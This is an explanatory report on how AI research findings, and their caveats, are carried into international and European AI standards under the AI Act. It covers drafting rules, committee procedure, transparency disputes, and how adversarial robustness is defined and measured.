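# How AI safety research becomes technical standards, and what is lost on the way

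## The route from a research paper to a requirement

A technical standard is a document in which a recognised body sets out agreed rules, guidelines or characteristics for repeated use. Standards cover subjects as different as paper sizes and how laboratories measure lead in food. Since the late 2010s, standards bodies have also written them for artificial intelligence (AI). AI standards define terms such as robustness and bias, describe methods for testing systems, and set requirements for the companies that build or use them. An auditor can check whether a company meets those requirements, and a customer or regulator can rely on the result.

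Much of the technical content of a standard comes from research. Researchers hedge the findings they report in papers on AI systems, for instance by limiting a finding to the data, attack or model for which they showed it. Most readers of the standard will never see the paper. They work on products that the researchers did not test, and they need to know what to do. Before a finding reaches them, it goes through a committee, several rounds of comments, one or more votes and a set of drafting rules. A hedge can get lost at any of these points, or end up in a part of the standard that is not binding.

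### Who writes AI standards

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), both based in Geneva, publish most international standards. Their members are national standards bodies. Their joint committee for information technology has a subcommittee, SC 42, founded in 2017, that writes the international AI standards. Countries nominate experts, who draft the standards in working groups, and each country has one vote.

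CEN and CENELEC, the European counterparts of ISO and IEC, set up a joint committee called JTC 21 in June 2021 to write AI standards, including those that support the AI Act, the European Union's law on AI. According to the European Commission, experts from industry, society and academia can apply to join through their national standards body.

Staff at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the US Department of Commerce, write guidance on AI, often with outside researchers, and ask the public to comment on drafts. Countries do not vote on the result. In China, the Standardization Administration oversees national standards, and technical committees under it draft them.

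These bodies publish documents of very different force:

| Document | Can it contain requirements? | Force |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC technical report | No | Informs only |
| ISO/IEC technical specification | Yes | Voluntary; often for a subject still under development |
| ISO/IEC international standard | Yes | Voluntary; countries may adopt it as a national standard |
| European Standard (EN) | Yes | Voluntary for companies; national bodies must adopt it and withdraw conflicting standards |
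| Harmonised standard cited in the EU's Official Journal | Yes | Voluntary, but a system that meets it counts as meeting the law it covers |
| NIST guidance on AI | Mostly advice | Voluntary |
| Chinese national standard | Yes | Mandatory with the prefix GB, recommended with GB/T |

A standards body can signal uncertainty through the type of document it publishes. CEN-CENELEC's *Internal Regulations Part 2* (2026) reserves the technical specification for cases such as doubtful consensus or a subject that is still developing, and the ISO/IEC definition is nearly the same. Readers who know these rules will take the label as a warning. A technical report has the most room for conflicting results and open questions, but no company can claim conformity with it because it contains no requirements.

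### From proposal to publication

SC 42 follows the procedure in Part 1 of the ISO/IEC Directives, the rulebook ISO and IEC share. ISO (2026) told its committees to apply the new edition (ISO/IEC, 2026) from 5 October 2026. Nearly all existing AI standards therefore began under earlier editions, which had the same main stages but some different time limits.

A subject that is too immature for a standard can start as a preliminary work item, which lapses after 24 months without progress. The formal process starts with a new work item proposal, on which members normally have 12 weeks to vote. Two-thirds of the voting P-members (countries that take an active part) must approve it, and at least five of those in favour, or four in a small committee, must nominate experts. The working group then writes a working draft.

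An expert can bring in a finding from a paper at this point. The copyright clause in Part 1 mentions journal articles as one possible source of a standard's content, alongside national standards, original research and descriptions of commercial products. The clause covers permission to reproduce the material, but sets no rule on how faithfully a committee must carry over an article's findings.

The committee draft comes next and goes to the member countries for at least eight weeks of comments. ISO/IEC treat this as the main stage for considering national comments, and the committee has to answer every one. The chair decides when there is consensus, which under ISO/IEC rules requires the absence of sustained opposition on substantial issues by "any important part of the concerned interests", but not unanimity. The committee's leadership judges whether an objection qualifies as such opposition.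 If it does, the leadership must try in good faith to resolve it, but the objector has no veto. The committee can therefore record a lone researcher's objection in the minutes and still leave out the caveat the researcher wanted.

The enquiry draft goes to all national bodies for a 12-week vote. It passes if two-thirds of the votes cast by P-members are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are negative. Abstentions do not count, and neither do negative votes without technical comments. If the committee then makes technical changes, it usually circulates a final draft for a six-week vote that requires the same majorities. If it makes none, the draft can go straight to publication. ISO and IEC accept no further technical changes at the final vote and file any comments for the next review, so in practice the enquiry is the last good opportunity to restore a hedge that was lost along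 the way.

At their default lengths, these ballots and comment periods add up to 38 weeks, not counting time for drafting or answering comments. A project that has not reached the final vote after 36 months is cancelled automatically, although an international standard can get one extension of up to a year. A committee that cannot settle its technical disputes by then may publish a technical specification in the meantime.

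A European standard that supports an EU law has an extra step at the start and another at the end. Pouget, Holtman and Emborg (2023, updated 2025) describe the sequence in a guide to standard-setting under the AI Act. The Commission first sends a request that names the parts of the law to cover. The committee writes a draft, and national bodies comment and vote on the enquiry draft (prEN), then hold a formal vote on the final text. CEN's *Voting policy* sets separate approval criteria for the formal vote when the Commission has requested the standard. CEN and CENELEC then publish the standard. Finally, the Commission assesses it and, if satisfied, cites it in the Official Journal.

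Two features of the European procedure make it easier for a qualification to be lost. National bodies often send conflicting comments at the enquiry, and Pouget and colleagues note that a working group may resolve a dispute by leaving out the controversial material. A contested qualification could easily be dropped this way. European committees also prefer to build on ISO/IEC texts where these fit the law, so a qualification that SC 42 has removed may already be missing when JTC 21 starts work.

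Harmonised standards in all fields took an average of 6.1 years from request to citation, according to a Commission figure for 2024 cited in CEN-CENELEC's 2026 position paper, *Unlocking Europe's Prosperity*. *Unlocking Europe's Prosperity* cites the figure in answer to a complaint that the process takes eight years, and attributes about half of the time to the Commission's side. Drafting alone averaged 3.1 years for texts written in Europe and 4.4 years for those based on ISO/IEC work. Even at 6.1 years, an AI model that researchers tested before drafting began will be several generations old when the standard takes legal effect.

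CEN and CENELEC are shortening the procedure. Under the plan in their *Improving the EN Development Process*, a draft with a positive enquiry will go straight to publication by default from the first quarter of 2027. A formal vote will follow only if the committee makes technical changes after the enquiry. This saves time but makes late corrections harder, because a committee that wants to restore a condition at that point will have to hold another vote.

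### The drafting rules

Part 2 of the Directives governs the wording of standards. The current edition (ISO/IEC, 2021) gives a handful of verbs fixed meanings so that users can tell what is compulsory. CEN and CENELEC have adopted these rules with small changes.

| Verb | What it expresses | What happens to a researcher's hedge |
|---|---|---|
| shall | A requirement: no deviation if a company claims conformity | It has to become a condition that someone can check, or move elsewhere |
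| should | A recommendation: one suitable course, others remain open | "Works in some cases" easily turns into "do this" |
| may | A permission | "May improve accuracy" would read as leave to improve it |
| can | A possibility or a capability | "Can improve accuracy" is correct, but gives no idea how often |
| must | A constraint from outside the standard, such as a law of nature | Not available for requirements |

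Researchers constantly use "may" to mark uncertainty, which conflicts with its meaning in standards. A drafter has to replace it, normally with "can", which covers anything from a rare effect to a dependable one. To avoid misreading, ISO and IEC allow only set verbal forms in provisions, so finer degrees of doubt in a paper, such as "tends to" or "appears to", have no standard equivalent.

Drafters may include only requirements that can be verified objectively. They may not use phrases like "strong enough", which are subjective, or set a requirement for a product's reliability or lifetime if no known test can confirm it in a reasonably short time. Wherever possible, they must also specify performance and leave the design to the manufacturer. In the ISO/IEC example, the standard should require a table to pass a test of strength and stability rather than prescribe four wooden legs.

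This works well where a field has settled measurements. Pouget and colleagues give the example of food safety, where experts can set a maximum lead content in parts per million and a laboratory can test for it. They doubted that experts could find similar numbers for high-risk AI, because the systems are too diverse and too new, and they expected standards that describe processes and call for expert judgement. An auditor can easily check whether a company followed a process, such as running a test and recording the result, but a process requirement can leave open how good the result must be.

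Part 2 also separates normative from informative text. Normative text defines the document's scope or contains its provisions. Informative text, which includes notes, introductions and many annexes, helps the reader understand or use the document. A careful engineer will read a caveat in a note, but a company can ignore it and still conform to the standard.

Lawyers might see less of a gap between requirements and informative text. Writing in the newsletter of KAN, a German body that represents occupational safety interests in standardisation, Miesner and Mattiuzzo (2015) warned that in a dispute judges and contractual partners could still expect a company to have known and observed content that is not a requirement. They advised committees to decide clearly whether they need a requirement and, if not, to consider dropping the content. This advice is sensible for legal clarity, but it could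 also remove a paper's hedges, because most of them end up in the informative text.

### An invented finding in four versions

The following finding is invented, as are the three standard texts made from it. A paper might report it like this:

> Random noise of up to 2% per pixel cut the accuracy of our pedestrian detector from 94% to 81% on 5,000 daytime images from one city. After we trained the detector on noisy images, its accuracy under the same noise was 91%. We tested one detector. We did not test night-time images or changes chosen by an attacker, and the gain may not carry over to either.

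A committee could put it in a note:

> NOTE Training an image detector on noisy images can improve its accuracy under random noise, but does not necessarily protect it against an attacker.

The note keeps the most important limit, which concerns attackers. It omits every number, the daytime images and the researchers' use of a single detector. The word "can" accurately reflects the finding, and the note does not require anyone to act.

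As a recommendation the text gets shorter:

> The provider should train image detectors on noisy images to improve their robustness.

The wording no longer mentions the attacker or includes the word "random". It uses "robustness", which covers far more than the researchers measured, and refers to image detectors in general, although they tested only one. These changes were avoidable. The rules would equally have allowed "Where random sensor noise is likely, the provider should ...". But each condition makes the sentence longer and gives national bodies something else to disagree about.

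The requirement looks the most scientific of the three:

> The accuracy of the detector under random noise of up to 2% per pixel shall be at least 90%.

The requirement keeps the type and size of the noise because the test needs them. It leaves out the training method, in line with the preference for performance over design, and so also loses the comparison that was the paper's actual result. The committee has added a threshold that a system must reach to pass, which the researchers never proposed. They measured 91% on one set of images, and the committee rounded that into a pass mark for every detector. The requirement is also not yet properly verifiable, since two laboratories with different images would get different results. To fix this, the committee would have to specify the test images, and "daytime, one city" might then return as a test condition.

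Under the verifiability rule, a hedge that describes the conditions of an experiment can survive as part of a test method. An auditor cannot measure an admission of ignorance, such as "we did not test attackers", so it tends to be dropped or moved to a note. A committee that wants to keep it can limit the scope, which is normative, to random noise, or write that the provider shall list untested conditions in the test report. An auditor can check that requirement by reading the report.

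### Why a European requirement weighs more

ISO/IEC standards and NIST guidance impose no duties by themselves, but a contract or law can create a duty by referring to them. Without such a reference, a company that follows a NIST practice has evidence of good faith and perhaps a better system, but no special legal status. If the practice rests on a finding whose caveats were left out, the company can depart from it and explain why.

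A harmonised standard is one that CEN, CENELEC or ETSI (the third European standards organisation, which covers telecommunications) has written at the European Commission's request to support an EU law. Using the standard is voluntary, but once the Commission has cited it in the Official Journal, a system that meets it has a presumption of conformity with the legal requirements the standard covers. The Commission describes this as shifting the burden of proof to public authorities, which must then show that the system does not comply. Drafts do not have this effect, and neither do published standards that the Commission has not yet cited.

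Suppose a cited standard on robustness contained the invented requirement. A provider whose detector scored 90.5% under random noise could point to the standard, even though an attacker might easily fool the same detector, as the original researchers had warned. An authority could still challenge the provider, but it would have to bring the evidence itself. If the same sentence were in a NIST guide instead, the provider would have no presumption to rely on.

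The process has safeguards. A cited standard comes with an annex that maps its clauses to the law, which limits the presumption of conformity to what the standard covers. Commission officials attend JTC 21 meetings as observers, and the Commission checks the published text against the AI Act before citing it. Under the published procedures, no one is formally responsible for comparing the standard with the research, so this happens only if an expert or a national body takes it up.

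Outsiders can also make part of that comparison, by setting the wording of a paper beside the wording of a draft or a standard. The reasons for a change are harder to find, because European experts may not disclose their discussions or working drafts, and the ISO/IEC report that answers the comments on an enquiry draft goes to the national bodies. Anyone tracing a finding therefore has to begin with what the research showed, and for which data, models and attacks. They then need the exact words of the standard, including the verb, whether the text is normative or informative, what stage the document had reached, and which people and organisations wrote it. Only then can they say what changed, and whether a missing hedge was lost, moved to a note or turned into a condition of the test.

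## The European standards for the AI Act: who wrote them and why they were late

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and puts its heaviest duties on providers of high-risk AI systems. These are systems that could seriously harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights, for example in hiring, law enforcement or critical infrastructure. Article 15 requires these systems to achieve an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, but gives no figures. The harmonised standards are meant to define what counts as appropriate.

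EU product law has divided the work this way since 1985, mainly to keep goods physically safe. The European Ombudsman wrote in a September 2025 letter, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, that for AI, CEN and CENELEC also have to make "broader discretionary choices" about how companies should design and use high-risk systems so that fundamental rights are adequately protected.

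### Ten subjects in 23 months

The Commission sent its request to CEN and CENELEC on 22 May 2023, more than a year before the EU adopted the Act. It asked for standards on ten subjects, which JTC 21 has divided among the texts below. The prefix "prEN" marks a draft.

| Subject | Article of the AI Act | Main European text |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | 9 | prEN 18228 |
| Data quality and governance | 10 | prEN 18284 (datasets), prEN 18283 (bias) |
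| Record-keeping (logging) | 12 | prEN 18229-1 |
| Transparency and information for users | 13 | prEN 18229-1 |
| Human oversight | 14 | prEN 18229-1 |
| Accuracy | 15 | prEN 18229-2 |
| Robustness | 15 | prEN 18229-2 |
| Cybersecurity | 15 | prEN 18282 |
| Quality management | 17 | EN 18286 |
| Conformity assessment | 43 | prEN 18285 |

JTC 21 first planned prEN 18229 as a single "trustworthiness framework" and later split it into two parts. It can therefore finish the part on logging, transparency and human oversight before it agrees on accuracy and robustness.

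The deadline was 30 April 2025, according to Skadden's *EU Standardization Supporting the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), a law firm's note for companies. That left 23 months for the whole process, including the enquiry and the votes. Drafting alone usually takes about three years, so the missed deadline was predictable.

### What held the drafts up

JTC 21 started work on standards for a law that legislators were still negotiating. In June 2025, after the first deadline had passed, the Commission replaced its original request for standards with one based on the adopted Act. The new request covers high-risk systems and requires CEN and CENELEC to report every six months, including on how they have involved small companies and civil society.

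JTC 21 also had to write its own quality management standard, although it had seemed able to build on ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 standard on management systems for AI. The Commission examined that standard and found it unsuitable for Article 17. The Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) explains that ISO understands risk as risk to the organisation, whereas the AI Act is about risk to health, safety and fundamental rights. A company that manages risks to itself well could still neglect risks to other people.

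The quality of the drafts also contributed to the delay. In February 2025, two months before the deadline, about a dozen officials reviewed all of them. The main problems, the European Commission later told the Ombudsman, were the level of detail in the technical requirements, how the standards fitted together, and their structure and scope, so the drafts needed more than editing.

The reviewers used a checklist that CEN-CENELEC and the Commission had agreed on for consultants who assess standards. Among other things, a standard should be clear enough to "leave no room for arbitrary choices", and its tests should be reproducible and able to show objectively that a system meets the law. These criteria are reasonable, but like the drafting rules, they give drafters a reason to remove a researcher's hedges. None of the criteria the Commission described to the Ombudsman concerns whether a requirement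 reflects the research behind it.

Outsiders cannot easily tell how much each of these problems contributed to the delay. The Commission said it was "aware and concerned" and had urged CEN and CENELEC to act. Article 41 of the Act allows the Commission to write its own "common specifications" in place of missing or inadequate standards. The Commission had no plans to do so, but said it might issue guidance to fill the gaps and would reconsider if the finished standards were unsatisfactory.

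### The measures of October 2025

The technical boards of CEN and CENELEC, which supervise all their committees, met from 14 to 16 October 2025 and adopted what they called an exceptional package of measures, meant to make the standards available by the last quarter of 2026. *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* sets out the measures.

The boards asked JTC 21 to set up a small drafting group of experts who were already active, to finish six of the most delayed drafts. The working groups that had been writing these drafts would receive them "for information and final comments" before they went to the enquiry as usual. If the result of the enquiry was positive, CEN and CENELEC would skip the formal vote and publish the standard. JTC 21 would start work on the next version right after publication and deal with any comments from the enquiry in that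 version.

CEN-CENELEC defended the package as a temporary measure that balanced timely delivery with inclusiveness. They said they had consulted "institutional partners" and the organisations that represent consumers, workers, small companies and environmental interests. They added that the enquiry would stay open to everyone.

The enquiry stays open, but a comment made there loses most of its immediate effect. Suppose a researcher notices that a requirement in an enquiry draft relies on a defence that its inventors tested only against random noise. The researcher persuades a national body to submit a comment, but the draft gets enough votes anyway. Under the October rules, the committee publishes the text unchanged. If the Commission then cites it, companies can rely on the uncorrected requirement until a new edition appears, for which nobody has promised a date. CEN and CENELEC's general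 plan for 2027 is milder because it leaves room for corrections before publication.

The measures also moved drafting from working groups that any expert could join to a few people. This probably made the texts more consistent, which the Commission wanted. But an expert who isn't one of them and knows the limits of a particular finding now sees the draft only when it is nearly finished.

ISO and IEC objected as well. European and international committees can develop a text together and vote on it in parallel, which spares companies two different standards on the same subject. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU AI standard setters’ pause of consensus process has international fallout* that the ISO/IEC committee on AI had decided against developing two key standards for the AI Act in parallel, because the Europeans had suspended their consensus process. The United States and others opposed the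 European side's leadership of the work. ISO and IEC members would have been asked to share a text that the European side could publish before answering comments on it.

A standard that Europe writes alone can follow the AI Act more closely. But it loses the comments of American and Asian experts, some of whom work where much of the research on AI systems takes place.

### EN 18286, the first to finish

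EN 18286, on quality management systems, was further along than the six delayed drafts. Its enquiry opened at the end of October 2025. iTeh Standards' catalogue entry *Artificial intelligence* records that a vote on formal approval closed on 11 June 2026, which suggests that the standard went through a formal vote instead of using the shortcut.

CEN and CENELEC adopted EN 18286 on 12 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation. *EN 18286 in the Spotlight*, CEN-CENELEC's announcement of its publication, says the standard "changes everything" and calls it the first in support of the AI Act.

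Digital Policy Alert also reports that the Commission has cited the standard in the Official Journal, through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274, with effect from 14 October 2026. Going by those dates, the standard was published just over three years after the request and cited about three years and five months after it. It was well past the Commission's deadline, but quick compared with the average of 6.1 years.

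It is not entirely clear how much legal protection the citation gives. In a recital of the replacement request, the European Commission describes the presumption of conformity as covering Articles 9 to 15, which would leave out Article 17, on quality management. But when the Commission assessed ISO/IEC 42001, it treated Article 17 as a provision for which a standard could give the presumption, and CEN-CENELEC present EN 18286 as a clearer route to showing conformity with that article. A company that wants to rely on the standard should read the implementing decision and the annex that maps the clauses to the law.

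EN 18286 is also the text in the table that depends least on experiments with AI models. It specifies how a provider should set up and maintain its governance, documentation and control over a system's life cycle. An auditor can check all this without knowing how a model behaves under attack. The experts could therefore agree on it without agreeing how to measure robustness or bias, which may partly explain why it came first.

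### The other drafts and the new dates

Every other European text in the table was still a draft when CEN and CENELEC published EN 18286. Their target for the drafts covered by the October measures remained the last quarter of 2026.

The Act originally gave providers two or three years to prepare, as the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, explained in an October 2024 brief. The duties for most high-risk uses listed in the Act would have applied from 2 August 2026, and those for AI in products such as machinery and medical devices from 2 August 2027. Without standards, providers facing the 2026 deadline would have had little more than the Act's general wording to guide them.

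The legislators moved the dates instead. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, mentions the delayed standards in its second recital. According to the Future of Life Institute's online edition of the text, *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the regulation postpones the high-risk duties and entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first of those duties would have applied. In its November 2025 proposal, the Commission named 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 as the latest dates for the two groups.

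The postponement weakens the case for holding comments over to a second edition. The boards adopted that measure when the duties were about to apply and providers had no standards to work with. Now that the duties apply later, JTC 21 could answer the enquiry comments before publishing the first edition and still deliver it before providers need it. The Commission would have to accept a longer wait, and companies would have less time to adapt to the final wording.

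### Who holds the pen

National standards bodies, such as DIN in Germany and AFNOR in France, send experts to JTC 21, who draft the standards in its working groups. A national delegation represents each country at the committee's plenary meetings, and the national body casts the country's vote on a draft. A national body may therefore vote on a technical detail that none of its own experts has studied. A multinational company can have employees in several national delegations.

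Each working group has a convenor, who chairs the meetings and leads the search for consensus. The convenor has no extra vote but has a lot of influence over which comments the group discusses at length. Small Business Standards, an association that represents small and medium-sized companies, convenes the working group on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment, so big companies do not hold all of these posts.

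Four organisations have a special status under EU law: Small Business Standards, ANEC for consumers, ECOS for the environment and ETUC for trade unions. They are often called "Annex III organisations", after the part of the EU's standardisation regulation that lists the criteria for them. They can comment, draft and persuade, but only national members vote. The European Commission reported that ANEC had experts in all of JTC 21's working groups, while ECOS seemed to follow the work without taking an active part in technical discussions. Other civil society groups, including 5Rights, Equinet and Algorithm Audit, also take part.

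The Commission's observers are seven officials, five of them from the AI Office unit that supervises the Act's implementation. They explain the law and warn the experts when a draft is unlikely to pass the final review, but they do not draft or vote. An observer's opinion can still carry more weight than a delegate's, because the experts know that the observers' colleagues will later decide whether to cite the standard. This influence concerns whether the standard fits the law. The Commission says it has no power to interfere with technical content as long as the standard meets the legal requirements, and a standard could meet them while overstating a research finding.

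Consultants are the hardest group to classify, because some are independent specialists and others work for clients with an interest in the outcome. CEN and CENELEC do not require them to disclose their clients publicly.

### Counting the members

CEN and CENELEC do not publish a list of JTC 21's members, so Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels group that campaigns against corporate influence on EU policy, tried to identify them. By early January 2025 it had found 143. More than half came from companies or consultancies, 16% from academia and 9% from civil society. That is about 23 academics and 13 people from civil society to cover ten subjects.

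The Commission replied that it could see the full list of registered members and that there were more than 200, so Corporate Europe Observatory, which had found 143, had missed at least 57. On the lowest figures that fit these statements (200 members in all, and 72 people from companies and consultancies among the 143), the corporate share of the whole committee could have been anywhere between 36% and about 65%. The 143 may not be typical, because people who advertise their committee work are easier to find. A head count also does not measure how much each member writes. One employee whom a company pays to work on standards full-time may produce more text than five academics who come when their teaching allows.

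JTC 21's task group on inclusiveness launched its own survey on 14 March 2025. According to the European Commission, the survey shows that civil society, public authorities, academics and independents together make up more than half of the experts. This may be compatible with Corporate Europe Observatory's count, although the two seem to conflict. A self-employed consultant would be grouped with the consultancies in that count but might tick "independent" in the survey. Members also classify themselves in the survey, and those who care about inclusiveness may be more likely to answer. The results are on CEN-CENELEC's internal platform, so outsiders cannot check how many people answered.

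In January 2025 the European Commission acknowledged that "industry still represents the majority of participants" and called this a functional feature of technical standards. A year later it cited the survey. Both times it said it had no official figures. Business is probably the largest single interest in the committee, but nobody outside the committee can say by how much.

The Commission's defence of industry's role is partly persuasive. Companies know how developers build and test AI systems, and they will have to apply the standards. But they also have an interest in requirements that their products can already meet. A hedge can hurt a company, for instance by obliging it to test more conditions, or help it by giving it a reason to treat a finding as irrelevant to its system. Industry experts may therefore want some hedges kept, and academics may want some removed.

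Money affects who can attend the working groups. They meet for years, and universities rarely reward staff for the time they spend there. The Commission cites StandICT.eu, an EU-funded scheme that pays experts who need support, and further grants for recruiting experts from academia, civil society and small companies. It also gives the four Annex III organisations regular funding for all their standards work, of which AI is only a part: on average €1.65 million a year for Small Business Standards, €1.37 million for ANEC, €833,000 for ECOS and €366,000 for ETUC. The Commission's 2025 evaluation of the system found that these organisations still struggled with the length of the process and the cost of taking part.

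Corporate Europe Observatory also objected to the Irish standards body holding a February 2024 plenary meeting at Microsoft's office in Dublin. The European Commission replied that the national host chooses the venue, and that a university hosted the next plenary in Bath. A meeting's venue is weak evidence of influence on the text. Knowing who proposed which sentence would be much better evidence, but only insiders can find that out.

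### The Ombudsman's inquiry

Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, in July 2025. It wanted the Commission to apply rules like those for its own expert groups by publishing members' affiliations, making consultants name their clients, releasing minutes and working documents, and ensuring a better balance of interests. Anjinho opened case 1974/2025/MIK on 26 September 2025.

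In January 2025 the Commission wrote that it was "not responsible for the content" that CEN and CENELEC produce. Anjinho found this hard to reconcile with the Court of Justice's 2016 ruling in *James Elliott Construction* that the Commission must subject their work to "detailed monitoring". In its reply of February 2026, the Commission accepted the duty to monitor and said it did so through its observers, the February 2025 review and the assessment before citation. It maintained that the technical content is a matter for CEN and CENELEC, which are private organisations.

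The Commission refused to apply the rules for expert groups to CEN-CENELEC's committees. Members of expert groups must declare that they have no conflict of interest, and the same requirement would exclude every company that provides AI systems. This is a good argument against adopting all the rules, but not against publishing members' affiliations, since a committee can admit interested parties and still disclose who they are. On publishing affiliations, the Commission said only that someone would have to assess the effect on CEN-CENELEC's business model.

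CEN and CENELEC answered in an annex to the Commission's reply. They cited their confidentiality rules and said they had done more than was customary to inform the public about AI standards, giving as examples a website, a LinkedIn group and a newsletter with about 500 subscribers. CEN-CENELEC JTC 21's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reports on European and international work, but carries a disclaimer that it does not represent the official position of the bodies it covers. Outsiders can use it to follow the schedule, but it is no substitute for reading the drafts.

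Anjinho made her decision on 25 November 2026 and announced it two days later. According to the summary in the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), she found no maladministration. She thought that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, that it reviewed the substance of standards before approving them, and that it was working to involve civil society more. But she encouraged it to use its available means to make the bodies' procedures more transparent, and made a series of suggestions.

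The European Ombudsman's suggestions do not legally bind the Commission, so it can leave things as they are, though the headline of the Ombudsman's news release, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), might lead readers to think that the complainant had won. The inquiry was useful to outsiders because the Commission's reply is the fullest public account of how JTC 21 works.

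### Getting hold of the texts

CEN and CENELEC own the copyright in their standards, and national bodies sell copies to fund part of the system. A researcher who wants to know whether a standard reports a finding correctly may therefore have to buy it first, and cannot freely post the relevant pages for colleagues to check.

On 5 March 2024, the Court of Justice ruled that harmonised standards form part of EU law because of their legal effects, and that there is an overriding public interest in disclosing them, since people must be able to find out what the law requires of them. Two non-profit organisations, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, had asked the Commission for copies of harmonised standards, most of them on toy safety, and the Commission had refused in order to protect the standards bodies' commercial interests. Since the ruling, anyone in the EU can ask the Commission for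 a harmonised standard under the rules on access to documents, but the ruling did not abolish copyright or oblige national bodies to stop selling copies.

The European Commission reads the ruling narrowly. It argues that a standard becomes part of EU law only when the Official Journal cites it, so there is no such right to a draft, or even to a published standard awaiting citation. It draws the same conclusion for minutes, agendas and experts' contributions, and says it must refuse access to preparatory material because disclosure would harm CEN-CENELEC's commercial interests. The Ombudsman was more cautious, noting in *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, a letter of 30 April 2026, that the Court had taken no position on minutes, agendas and lists of participants. A court may still have to decide whether the right covers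 them.

A request for documents can fail before anyone weighs the public interest. When Corporate Europe Observatory asked for the minutes of one working group and the affiliations of the experts, the Commission replied in August 2025 that it did not receive the minutes directly and held no documents showing affiliations. Several Commission officials can log in to the platform where CEN-CENELEC keep JTC 21's papers. The platform lists the national body that appointed each expert, but not the expert's employer.

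If the citation was reported correctly, EN 18286 is the only standard written for the AI Act that the ruling covers, as the Commission reads it. Outsiders depend on the enquiry to see the others. Anyone can comment on an enquiry draft through a national body, but the terms for reading it differ from country to country, and the comment period lasts only weeks. A researcher whose work the draft relies on may not hear about it. Committee members have access to working drafts but may not pass them on, and the code of conduct forbids them to reveal who said what without consent, unless the official minutes record it. A member who suspects that a draft misrepresents a paper therefore cannot simply send the passage to the researchers who wrote the paper and ask.

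Once a standard has been cited, anyone can request the text, but correcting it is slow. An EU member state or the European Parliament can lodge a formal objection if the standard does not fully satisfy the legal requirements it is supposed to cover, and the Commission can then restrict or withdraw the citation. A researcher cannot lodge an objection. If the complaint is that the standard leaves out a caveat from the research, it can succeed only if the objector shows that the standard falls short of the law as a result.

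## Robustness: a relative finding becomes an absolute definition and a pass mark

Robustness is about how a model behaves when its input changes, which a company doesn't need to know to set up quality management. Article 15 of the AI Act requires an appropriate level of robustness, so standards writers must define the term and say how much is enough. Researchers can measure robustness precisely, but only for one kind and size of change at a time.

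### What researchers measure

For attacks on classifiers (models that sort inputs into categories), a common measure is accuracy under the worst perturbation up to a given size:

> A(ε) = (number of test examples i for which f(xᵢ + δ) = yᵢ for every δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε) / n

Here n is the number of test examples, xᵢ is an input, such as an image, and yᵢ is its correct label. The model f takes an input and returns a label. The perturbation δ is a change that an attacker adds to the input, ‖δ‖ is its size, and ε is the largest size the tester allows. An input counts only if the model still labels it correctly after every permitted change.

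At ε = 0 the attacker cannot change anything, so A(0) is ordinary accuracy. As ε grows, A(ε) falls or stays the same, so a score means little without the ε at which it was measured.

How the tester measures the size of a change also matters. If ‖δ‖ is the largest change to any single pixel, an ε of 2% lets an attacker alter every pixel slightly, but not put a black sticker on a stop sign. This limit usually also rules out turning the image by a few degrees, which a person would hardly notice, because it changes some pixels a lot. A model that does well against one of these changes may do badly against another.

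Random noise is a much easier test to pass. The tester draws δ at random instead of searching for the worst one, and a random δ rarely fools the model.

Making a model more robust to attacks can reduce its accuracy on clean (unperturbed) data. An invented example shows why. A model sorts scans into "healthy" and "ill" using two features, texture and shape. Texture is always right, but its values for the two groups are only 0.2 apart. Shape has values 2 apart, but indicates the wrong group in 10% of scans. An attacker can change each feature by up to ε = 0.25, which is enough to give any ill scan the texture of a healthy one, and vice versa.

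| The model relies on | Accuracy on clean scans | Accuracy under attack (ε = 0.25) |
|---|---|---|
| Texture | 100% | 0% |
| Shape | 90% | 90% |

Even a model that classifies every clean scan correctly has 0% accuracy under attack, because the attacker can turn each scan into one that the model correctly assigns to the other group.

But the conflict arises only under some conditions. With ε = 0.05, the attacker cannot change the texture enough to close the gap, so the texture model scores 100% with or without an attack. The conflict would also disappear if shape always predicted the correct label.

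The trade-off between accuracy and robustness is less consistent in real models. *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) cites studies in which some network architectures balanced accuracy and resistance to attack better than others. It also cites evidence that batch normalisation, a common training technique, improves accuracy but makes some models more vulnerable. A standard that reflected these findings accurately would state that making a model more robust to attacks can reduce its accuracy, by an amount that depends on the data, the model and the size of the attack.

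### "Under any circumstances"

The ISO/IEC definition has none of these conditions. TR 24029-1, a technical report on neural networks published in March 2021 (ISO/IEC, 2021), defines a robust system as one that keeps performing as well as before "under any circumstances". The vocabulary standard ISO/IEC 22989 (ISO/IEC, 2022) has nearly the same definition, and CEN and CENELEC adopted that standard unchanged as a European standard in 2023. ISO/IEC 25059, which lists quality characteristics for AI systems, also uses the phrase. According to the software site arc42, it describes robustness as maintaining functional correctness (roughly, getting the right results) under any circumstances.

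No useful classifier can meet this definition if it is taken literally. If any change is allowed, an attacker can replace a photo of a pedestrian with a photo of an empty road. In the formula, ε then has no upper limit and xᵢ + δ can be any image. A model that can give more than one answer scores 0%, because the attacker can always swap in an image that produces a wrong answer. Only a model that gives every image the same answer keeps its original accuracy.

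Probably nobody on the committee meant this. A note to the 2021 definition says that the report mainly covers changes in input data, but that the wording is broader so as "not to exclude hardware failure" and other circumstances. That is a fair reason to cover more than input data, but it doesn't require the word "any". "Under specified circumstances" would also have covered hardware failure, if it was specified.

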